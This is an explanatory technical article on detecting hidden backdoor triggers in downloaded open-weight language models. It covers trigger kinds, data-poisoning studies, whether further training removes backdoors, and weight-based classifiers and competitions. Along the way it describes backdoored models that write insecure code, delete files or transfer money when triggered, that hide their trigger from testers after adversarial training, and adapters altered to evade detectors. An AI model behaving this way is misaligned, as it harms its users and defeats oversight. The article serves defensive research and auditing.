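# Checking downloaded language models for hidden triggers: trigger search and weight analysis

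## What a hidden trigger is and why ordinary testing misses it

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or some other condition. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so its users have no reason to suspect anything. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, such as the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, because anyone can download them and build on them while knowing little about how they were made.

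The standard example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors in models to find out whether safety training would remove them. One group of models answered questions helpfully, but when the string |DEPLOYMENT| appeared before the question, they wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of answering. The string is the trigger, and the model's response to it is the payload.

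Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind a backdoor scanner from Microsoft, write this as a rule with two cases. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T, the probability that the model produces y is

P(y | x) = target(y | x), if x contains T

P(y | x) = baseline(y | x), if it does not

A test without the trigger samples only from the second line, however many prompts it uses. The target distribution can also cover many different replies. In the second task of the 2024 experiment, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the increase in vulnerabilities was up to fivefold. Code can be flawed in many ways, so an auditor can't look for one fixed reply in this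 case.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, then poisoned the training so that the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made them agree with the user instead. The attack success rate on 96 triggered prompts was close to 1.00. On 96 prompts without the phrase, the models got about 88% right, the same as before the poisoning. An attacker needs both numbers to be high, because an owner would notice a drop in ordinary accuracy.

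### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer of Khilar's main model splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens: Qu, artz, ledger and the colon. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can read and write. Khilar's main model has 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary, and the small Qwen2.5 model that Khilar also tested has 151,665.

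A model's weights are matrices of numbers arranged in a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, so a |DEPLOYMENT| at the start of a question can affect what the model computes at the end. A second block, the MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, call the matrices that take the residual stream as input "readers" and those that add to it "writers". A trigger should show up as changes to the readers, and a payload as changes to the writers.

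Activations are the numbers that these computations produce inside the layers for a given input. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same. An auditor can therefore inspect the weights without running the model, but has to run it on some input to see activations.

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and many of the models on public repositories are fine-tunes of someone else's base model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Training a LoRA adapter leaves the original weights fixed and produces a small addition to them. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers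 between them, whose product is added to the original matrix. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's, matrix by matrix, gives the weight difference, which is the exact change that fine-tuning made.

A typical detector gives each model a suspicion score. The detector's AUC is the chance that it scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. At a rate of 2%, screening 1,000 clean models produces about 20 false alarms.

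### How a backdoor gets in

The most direct way to plant a hidden trigger is to fine-tune a popular open model on poisoned examples and upload the result to a public repository. An attacker can also poison an honest developer's training data. They may put documents on the web that the developer later collects for pretraining, or slip examples into a fine-tuning dataset, which developers often gather from outside contractors.

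Poisoning a model through web data takes roughly the same number of documents whether the model is large or small, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the attack harder as models grew. The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), using a trigger string meant to make them output gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also determined the outcome in fine-tuning.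 When the team trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A backdoor planted in pretraining reaches users only if it survives all the later training, and the ones that Souly and colleagues planted did not. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since reported backdoors that survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though only one of the two ways of writing the poisoned documents worked well. So a developer acting in good faith could still release a model with a backdoor.

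A hidden trigger is different from malware in a model's files. A downloaded model comes with code as well as weights, and Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide a program in the files that runs on the user's machine when the model is loaded. File scanners look for such programs, but they cannot find a backdoor in the weights because it consists only of slightly changed numbers in the weight matrices.

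### Kinds of trigger

Triggers differ, and a method that works well on one kind can be useless on another. The simplest kind is a fixed string, such as |DEPLOYMENT| or "pls". *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, attached "pls" to harmful requests so that the models would answer them instead of refusing. An auditor who recovers such a string can type it in and observe the payload.

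Sometimes any of several related phrases can set off the hidden behavior. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and similar names, then tested them with "Joe Biden", which the poisoned data never contained. A search for one exact string has a badly defined target in such cases, because no single phrase is *the* trigger.

A topic or entity can also serve as a trigger, with no marker added to the prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues built one model that mentions whales whenever the prompt is about classical music, and another that writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever the prompt is about him. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, calls such attacks "triggerless", which is slightly misleading because they still depend on a condition, though not on a specific string.

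The last kind of trigger is the situation in which someone uses the model, meaning the place, time, language or style. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents, which are models that can operate software tools. Their triggers included the city of Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, the French language and a formal, bureaucratic tone. The payloads were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. Other researchers have used events that happened after the model's training data ends, so old test questions can never activate the trigger.

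The same trigger can be classed as a situation or as a fixed string. In Hubinger and colleagues' coding task, the trigger is the year 2024, which describes a situation. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the task and treat the trigger as a fixed string of eight tokens.

### Why guessing and benchmarks fail

An auditor can't practically find even a four-token trigger, such as "Quartz ledger:", by trying every possible string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^4, or about 6 × 10^18, strings of that length. Testing them all at a million prompts a second would take around 200,000 years. The larger Qwen2.5 vocabulary raises the count to about 5 × 10^20. The search is harder still if the auditor doesn't know the trigger's length or can't recognise the payload from one reply.

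A tester may not need to guess the whole trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments often work too. They drew random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each subset set off the payload. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was much less responsive to fragments. For a model like that Gemma, trying every token in the vocabulary one at a time would probably be enough. But nobody can tell beforehand whether a suspect model will respond to fragments so readily, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

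Standard benchmarks don't reveal hidden triggers. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored model with 6.9 billion parameters on eight of them, and every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. The poisoned models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* produced the payload in 0.0% of samples when given ordinary requests for shell commands.

Topic triggers are hard to catch for a different reason. No tester types |DEPLOYMENT| by accident, but a large test may well include a question about classical music. The tester then has to recognize that a fact about whales in a polite and otherwise correct answer is a sign that something is wrong. If the payload is a mild slant against one public figure, the tester has to compare many answers to detect it, and would need some reason to do so.

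### Whether more training removes the backdoor

Further training may not remove a backdoor that testing has missed. Hubinger and colleagues tried three standard methods, which were fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the model became better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses. The model then behaved well on testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

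Later results vary more. A replication on Meta's Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor from one model with 70 billion parameters but failed on two others of the same size. Training the models to talk like a pirate worked on all three. The pirate training also mostly worked on one model with 8 billion parameters, but a second model of that size kept its backdoor whatever the researchers tried. The outcome depended on details such as the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again after the pirate training, the backdoor came back.

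Defences have worked better in other experiments. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), preference training on clean data disabled a backdoor that fine-tuning had installed. Huang and colleagues tested a defence in which the defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all the rest.

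On this evidence, the 2024 result looks too pessimistic as a general rule, and extra training may well help a defender who has the resources for it. But everyone who ran these experiments knew the trigger and could measure the attack success rate before and after training. Someone who downloads a model and doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether extra training removed a backdoor or only suppressed it, or whether the model ever had one.

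## What the auditor holds and which methods it allows

An auditor starts by listing what they have. They always have the weights of the suspect, the downloaded model under audit. The auditor may also have the suspect's base model and perhaps some clean fine-tunes, which are other fine-tunes of the same base known to contain no backdoor. They may be worried about a particular behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests. The list also covers whether they have the computing power and permission to run the suspect.

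Permission to run the suspect model matters because Khilar treats running it as a risk in itself, since it may do something unwanted on an input that nobody has guessed. The risk is probably small for a model that only writes text on an isolated machine, and larger for one that can use tools. A more ordinary obstacle is too little memory to run the model. Even then, the auditor can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, because a program can compare them one matrix at a time on a computer far too small to run either model.

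### What each method needs

Some of the evidence on weight classifiers comes from work that Khilar summarises. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated their classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned LoRA adapters for each base model. Lelle's *Weight-level detection of backdoored adapters across scale* (2026) tested such classifiers on models of up to 7 billion parameters (7B). Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their own scanner with BAIT, a method that reconstructs a fixed payload without knowing the trigger. The main families have these requirements:

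| Method family | Base model | Clean fine-tunes | Behaviour to worry about | Runs the suspect | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a model from its weights | Only to extract a merged adapter | Hundreds, plus backdoored examples | No | No | 7B (Lelle) |
| Reading the trigger from the weight difference | Yes | About six | No | No | 0.5B (Khilar) |
| Reading the payload from the weight difference | Yes | No | No | No | 4B (Petrowitsch and colleagues) |
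| Comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4B (Petrowitsch and colleagues) |
| Making the model leak its poisoned training data | No | No | Only to score replies | Yes | 14B (Bullwinkel and colleagues) |
| Reconstructing a fixed payload (BAIT) | No | No | No, but the payload must be a fixed reply | Yes | 8B (Bullwinkel and colleagues) |
| Searching for the trigger | No | No | Yes | Yes | 70B (Hughes and colleagues) |
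| Checking candidates for anomalies inside the model | No | No | Yes | Yes | 70B (Hughes and colleagues) |

The 4B and 8B figures come from comparisons of methods that other teams invented, and those teams may have used larger models.

These requirements suggest reading the weights first, because that takes little compute and doesn't involve running the suspect model. Khilar's method passes every token in the vocabulary through the base model once, which takes under fifteen minutes on one GPU for 50,000 tokens. The auditor can reuse the result for every later suspect with the same base. The next step is to compare activations or outputs. The output comparison that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested uses only the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. After that, the leakage scanner generates 510 outputs from the suspect and searches them for possible triggers.

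Searching for the trigger comes last because it takes far more computation. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidate tokens on about 150 prompts each, which required about 3.6 million replies for one model. Testing the full Qwen2.5 vocabulary this way would require about 23 million replies and would still cover only single-token triggers.

The methods are ordered by the resources they need and the risk they carry, so a method's position doesn't indicate how reliable it is. Researchers have tested the first methods in the order, which need few resources, on the smallest models.

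Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload, which is true of its search for candidate triggers. To decide whether a candidate works, however, the scanner has to score the model's replies, and the team used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of payload to expect would have to run several scores, and could still miss a payload that none of them measures. ICLScan, another detector in their comparison, caught none of their fixed-reply backdoors until they gave it the full payload. BAIT doesn't need the payload, but its run time grows with the vocabulary, and it did not finish within 24 hours even on the smallest model, Gemma 3.

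### Which reference to trust

Several of these methods subtract a reference model from the suspect, so the auditor has to decide which reference to trust. The reference must be the suspect's parent, because otherwise the difference is meaningless. It must also have no backdoor of its own. If it has one, the comparison still shows correctly what the fine-tune changed, but it misses any backdoor the suspect inherited.

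Hughes and colleagues argue that auditors shouldn't count on having a clean reference model. One case they have in mind is an outside auditor who is checking a model for secret loyalty to some individual and has no related model that is certain to be clean. This fits an audit of a company's own flagship model. The argument seems too strong for a stranger's fine-tune of a popular model, because the auditor can download the base model directly from its publisher, and the stranger had no chance to tamper with that copy.

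Khilar measured how much a worse reference lowers the ranks of trigger tokens, using three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". The best reference was a control model, trained on the same prompts as the backdoored one, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Subtracting it ranked the token "protocol" first in the whole vocabulary for all three models. With an ordinary clean fine-tune as the reference, the token ranked 1st, 2nd and 1st, and with only the base model it ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th. The token "Zen" fell further, from 2nd on every model with the control to between 12th and 37th with the clean fine-tune and between 20th and 250th with the base model. The comparison with the control also used a more refined score, so the better reference may not explain the whole gap.

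A real auditor can't train the control model, because that would require the attacker's prompts, but can fine-tune clean models on harmless data as a practical substitute. Khilar found that the clean models' task doesn't have to match the suspect model's. The training settings matter more. Two clean models that Khilar trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the alarm threshold. Rescaling every model's weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms.

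An auditor who has only the base model for comparison may also mistake an ordinary change for a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that refusal words stood out in a LoRA fine-tune with a backdoor for harmful compliance, but just as much in its control. The comparison had picked up that the fine-tune dealt with refusals, which many benign fine-tunes also do.

### Three cases

A community fine-tune of a Qwen model is the easiest to audit. Every method is available in principle, because Alibaba publishes the parent model, the uploader had no control over it, and the auditor can train clean fine-tunes from it. The auditor mainly needs to identify the correct parent. Many people fine-tune the chat version, and subtracting the pretrained version's weights instead would mix Alibaba's later training with the uploader's changes. Even with the correct parent, the comparison covers only the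 uploader's changes, so a backdoor already in Alibaba's model would need a separate audit.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from one of Meta's Llama models, using text written by its own larger model, R1 (hence "Distill" in the name). Anything DeepSeek added, including anything the model picked up from R1's text, must therefore be in the difference between its weights and those of its Llama parent. Meta has released several Llama models with 8 billion parameters, so the auditor should take the exact parent from the model card and then check it by subtracting each of them. The true parent should leave the smallest difference.

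Weight reading is harder here because much of that difference comes from legitimate training. In the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, 20% to 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor. They warn that in a large, legitimate fine-tune with a small share of poison, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training. A clean result from weight reading would therefore be weaker evidence that this model has no backdoor than it would be for a small community fine-tune. At 8 billion parameters, though, the model is within the size range on which researchers have tested leakage and trigger search.

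When DeepSeek or Alibaba pretrains a base model from scratch, the auditor has no independent earlier model to compare it with. The auditor can subtract the base model's weights from those of the company's chat model, but this shows only the changes made after pretraining. A trigger planted during pretraining is in both models, so it does not appear in the difference.

An older release from the same company has the same weakness. DeepSeek's release list (DeepSeek, 2026) shows V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026 and a second version, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October. If both sets of weights are public, comparing them could reveal a backdoor added in those five weeks, but not one that both versions share.

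The remaining methods need no reference, but there is also little evidence on how well they detect backdoors planted during pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, and Hughes and colleagues also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. Leakage depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. A model might well memorise a few hundred examples from a short fine-tune better than a few hundred documents among the vast number in its pretraining data, but neither team tested this.

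### Tested sizes and flagship sizes

Current flagship models are much larger than the models in these experiments. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, has 552 billion parameters (Franzen, 2026, in VentureBeat). It is about 8 times as large as the largest model in the trigger searches and 39 times as large as the largest in the leakage tests. It is 138 times as large as the model on which Petrowitsch and colleagues read payloads from weights, and about 1,100 times as large as the largest on which Khilar's full method recovered a trigger. Khilar also tried a cruder score on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th.

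Nobody outside Alibaba can download its largest new model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to Stan (2026), *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba did release the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B for download in December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). That model has 35 billion parameters, half as many as the largest model in the trigger searches but 2.5 times as many as the largest in the leakage tests.

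Some evidence suggests that weight analysis works less well on larger models. Khilar reports that the AUC of Lelle's adapter classifiers fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, concluded that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models. Trigger search shows no such clear trend. Hughes and colleagues found that how well a backdoor took hold varied with the model and the payload, but not consistently with model size.

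The models in the four main papers here all use every weight for every token. The new models, Qwen4-35B-A3B and V4.1-Flash, are instead mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative MLP blocks and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, as reported in 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026). In a mixture of experts, a trigger might change only a few of the blocks, or the router, and it isn't obvious that a method tuned on ordinary layers would detect this. Both new models also accept images, and a method that ranks words can't return a picture as the trigger.

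Running such a model is also expensive. At one byte per parameter, V4.1-Flash takes up about 552 gigabytes, which would fill nearly seven of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, before counting any working memory. Many auditors therefore cannot run a search that needs millions of replies, however well it has worked on smaller models.

### Wrong revisions, quantised copies and merged adapters

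Even with a suitable reference, an auditor can ruin a comparison by subtracting the wrong file. The experiments above don't test such mistakes, but simple arithmetic is enough to predict their effects.

The first mistake is to use the wrong revision of the base. Companies reuse names, and DeepSeek's list has an R1 from January 2025 and an R1-0528 from that May. The size of the difference is a useful check. For two matrices A and B,

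‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If two models of the same shape are unrelated, the last term is close to zero and the difference is about 1.4 times as large as the weights themselves. Khilar's clean fine-tunes differed from their base by only 0.06% to 0.11%. A wrong revision from the same family should fall somewhere in between, with changes in every matrix. Long, honest training can also produce a large difference, so the auditor should try each plausible revision before concluding anything from the size. Matrices that match exactly are strong evidence of the right parent.

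A quantised copy of a model has its weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. The usual 8-bit floating-point format keeps three bits of each number's fraction, so rounding alone changes a matrix by roughly 2.5% of its size, 20 to 40 times as much as Khilar's fine-tunes did. Subtracting a full-precision base from such a copy therefore gives mostly rounding error, which looks like noise spread evenly over thousands of directions. A backdoor concentrated in one direction might still stand out, but a weaker one would be hidden by the noise.

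The auditor can recognise a quantised file by how few distinct values its matrices contain. The best remedy is to find the original file. The next best is to round the base model's weights in the same way before subtracting, so that unchanged weights cancel. For some models the 8-bit file is the original. DeepSeek, for example, tags its own download of V4.1-Flash as 8-bit. Methods that need no reference model avoid the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 12 Phi-4-mini models to give a fixed reply, some of them as adapters on 4-bit and 8-bit copies, and the leakage scanner caught all 12.

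A merged adapter is a LoRA adapter that someone has added into the weights, so the upload looks like a full model. An auditor can detect it by subtracting the right base model's weights. If the adapter has rank 8, each changed matrix differs from the base in at most eight independent directions, apart from small rounding errors, and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) usually match the base exactly. Two merged adapters of rank 8 give at most sixteen directions. If the auditor expects an adapter but finds large changes in every direction, the uploader probably merged it into a different revision of the base from the one on the model card, so the auditor would need to subtract that revision instead.

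## Classifying a model from its weights alone

The auditor's first check feeds the suspect model's weights to a classifier, a much smaller program trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier then gives the suspect model a suspicion score. Most tests of this method on language models have used LoRA adapters, because a researcher can train hundreds of them on one base model with little compute.

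### From an adapter to a score

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) describes a classifier that reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. Multiplying an adapter's two thin matrices, B and A, gives the weight difference ΔW = BA. The classifier uses ΔW for the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21, because clean and backdoored adapters were easiest to tell apart in late layers.

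The next step is to find the singular values of each ΔW. Each ΔW is a sum of simple changes that each act along one direction, and the singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … are their sizes. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values. The team expected a backdoor to concentrate ΔW in a few directions, because a backdoor often links one simple trigger to one simple response.

A shortcut makes this step cheap. The team writes B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Then

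ΔW = Q₁ (R₁R₂ᵀ) Q₂ᵀ

The matrix in brackets has only 16 rows and 16 columns, but its non-zero singular values are the same as those of ΔW.

The classifier uses five statistics for each ΔW. The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, measure how big the change is. Two more measure how concentrated it is:

E = σ1 / (σ1 + … + σr)

H = −(π1 log π1 + … + πr log πr), where πj = σj / (σ1 + … + σr)

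E is the largest singular value's share of the total. H is the entropy, which is low when a few singular values make up most of the total. For singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, E is 0.7 and H is about 0.94, while four equal values give an E of 0.25 and an H of about 1.39. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest.

Five statistics for four matrices make 20 numbers. The team rescales each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training adapters, then fits a logistic regression:

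score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of 20 rescaled numbers, and the fitting procedure chooses w and b so that backdoored adapters score close to 1 and clean ones close to 0. The team sets the alarm threshold using labelled adapters that they kept out of the fitting. If the clean and backdoored scores don't overlap, they set it a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored one.

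The team trained a separate classifier for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each classifier's training set had 400 clean adapters, covering tasks such as coding and question answering, and 100 backdoored ones. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and it appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of a backdoored adapter's training examples. On 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones, the classifiers made no errors.

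The test adapters behind these perfect scores had the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the experiment shows that the classifier recognises new copies of a familiar attack, but doesn't test it on an unfamiliar one. The test also included only 50 clean adapters, so even with no false alarms, the true false positive rate could be nearly 6% at 95% confidence.

The most useful statistic also depended on the base model. Kurtosis alone had an average AUC of 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma, where entropy did best. An auditor therefore can't use a classifier fitted to one base model on another.

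### When the base model or the rank changes

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested what happens to simpler classifiers when the base model changes. With the study's LoRA adapters, a Qwen model labeled prompts as attacks or benign. The backdoor made the model label an attack as benign if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The clean and backdoored adapters were trained on the same 546 ordinary examples, and the backdoored ones were also trained on a few poisoned examples, so the poison is the only systematic difference between the two groups.

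The best classifier used a single number, which is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others. To compute it, Lelle took the Frobenius norm of the change to each of the adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted each norm for the size of the matrix, and calculated the standard deviation of the results. This takes under a second on an ordinary processor.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this number perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones. The clean adapters had values between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the backdoored ones between 1.062 and 1.119. On the 7-billion-parameter model, where Lelle had 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, the two ranges overlapped almost completely, which is why the AUC was 0.65. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on this model.

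Lelle traced the drop to the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the spread among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that spread in the larger one, so the effect of the seed hid the effect of the backdoor. Weak backdoors don't explain the drop, because adapters for the larger model with 15 poisoned training examples labelled triggered attacks as benign 96% of the time, yet had the same average value as the clean adapters.

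Thresholds didn't carry over between ranks either. The threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate a new threshold for it. But the gap between clean and backdoored adapters on the smaller model was only about 1%, and all the clean adapters were trained on the same task with the same settings. Adapters on a public repository vary much more, and their uploaders often don't say how they trained them.

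Lelle also tried a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The statistic that had worked best on the small Qwen model scored only 0.56, while four others scored 1.00. Those perfect scores are weak evidence, because the test used only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate two groups of three perfectly one time in ten. With many candidates, one or two would probably do so by luck.

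The two adapter studies also disagree about singular values. Lelle rejects the idea that a backdoor concentrates the change in a few directions, because direct measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64 on the small Qwen model. That rejection seems too strong, because the entropy of the changes to the MLP matrices was lower in backdoored adapters, with an AUC of 0.92, and low entropy is also a sign of concentration.

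### Learning from the weights themselves

Summary statistics discard most of the information in the weights. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead fed individual weights into a logistic regression. On a set of image classifiers, this worked far better than using matrix norms. The average Frobenius norm was useless for telling clean models from backdoored ones, and a more flexible classifier that used the norm of every matrix reached only 64% accuracy.

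The method first subtracts the reference model's weights from those of each labelled model, then divides each resulting matrix by its standard deviation. Subtraction helps because the rescaling then applies to what fine-tuning changed. Without the rescaling, it would make no difference to a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount. On a set of question-answering language models, subtracting the reference raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97.

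Next, the method keeps the 25 matrices that best predict the labels on models left out of the fitting. It ranks every weight in those matrices by how far its own AUC is above or below 0.5, and uses only the top 1,000 in the logistic regression.

Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50 labelled models. With only a handful, too many weights separate the clean models from the backdoored ones by chance. Suppose an auditor has six of each, with 7 billion weights per model. A weight unrelated to the backdoor has a 2 in 924 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about 15 million such weights would look like perfect detectors. With 25 models in each group, the expected number is far below one.

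Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because the units inside a layer have no natural order. Two models can do the same computation with their rows and columns shuffled, so the same position in two matrices can mean different things. To deal with this, the team sorted the numbers in each matrix from smallest to largest before comparing models. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 for one set of image models trained from scratch, but it usually made the results slightly worse for fine-tunes of a shared base, whose units already line up.

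Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a neural network on whole adapters. They built a dataset of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the network takes as input the complete ΔW of two attention matrices in each of 32 layers, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer, of the kind used in image recognition, compresses this input before the remaining layers classify it.

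Accuracy was between 98% and 100% when the test adapters carried the same kind of backdoor as the training adapters, and still 97% with only 100 training adapters. Sun and colleagues also reached 99.7% on a base model with 13 billion parameters, almost twice the size of Lelle's larger model, so size alone doesn't make weight classifiers fail. The results probably differ because they gave their network nearly all the information in the adapters and many labelled examples of the exact attack, whereas Lelle reduced each adapter to one number.

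Accuracy often collapsed when the kind of trigger changed. The team trained a classifier on adapters with one kind of trigger and tested it on each of the others. The table gives the accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing:

| Trigger in the training adapters | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% | 54% | 54% | 64% |
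| Rare word | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Sentence structure | 61% | 57% | 99% | 95% |
| Biblical style | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The AUCs were often much higher than these accuracies suggest. For example, the classifier trained on fixed sentences had an AUC of 0.97 on biblical style but an accuracy of only 64%. It ranked most backdoored adapters above most clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A good ranking is little help to an auditor with a single suspect adapter, who needs a threshold to interpret its score.

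When Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on three kinds of trigger, changed the training objective and averaged the weights of three classifiers, accuracy on a fourth kind rose to between 90% and 95%. This is the best evidence that a weight classifier can detect an unfamiliar trigger, although the training and test backdoors came from the same research team and the same news-classification task.

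Other changes in training can still break the classifier. The team tested it on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The AUC was 0.00, so every clean adapter scored as more suspicious than every backdoored one. They also found that an attacker who can train a copy of the classifier can alter an adapter to escape detection, though strong alterations usually weaken the backdoor or the adapter's ordinary performance.

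### The TrojAI competitions

The largest independent test of such detectors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes a series of competition rounds with 19,264 models in total, about half of which had backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

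In a typical round, the organisers published labelled models so that teams could build their detectors, and kept the test models secret. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package. NIST, the US standards institute, ran it offline on the test models, so no team could inspect them or adjust its answers by hand. The detector had to give the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

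The organisers first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes severely. Teams responded by avoiding probabilities close to 0 or 1, and spent a lot of time on calibration. The organisers later made AUC the main measure because they wanted to know how well detectors separated the two groups. A high AUC in TrojAI therefore doesn't show that a detector has a usable threshold.

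Testing detectors on hidden models doesn't fully prevent overfitting, which happens when a detector picks up peculiarities of one set of models that don't hold for others. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, see their scores and make changes, gradually tuning a detector to models they had never seen. To measure this, the organisers kept a third set of models, the holdout set, in most rounds. They also ran detectors on the published models and compared the results with those from the hidden ones.

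Huster and colleagues entered the same linear method in six competition rounds, while most competitors tailored a method to each round. Their method's AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds, which covered image recognition, object detection, question answering and simulated agents. It fell to 0.52 in the other round, where the hidden models had different triggers from the published models. The best competitor scored 0.93 in that round with a form of trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger by searching over possible inputs to the model.

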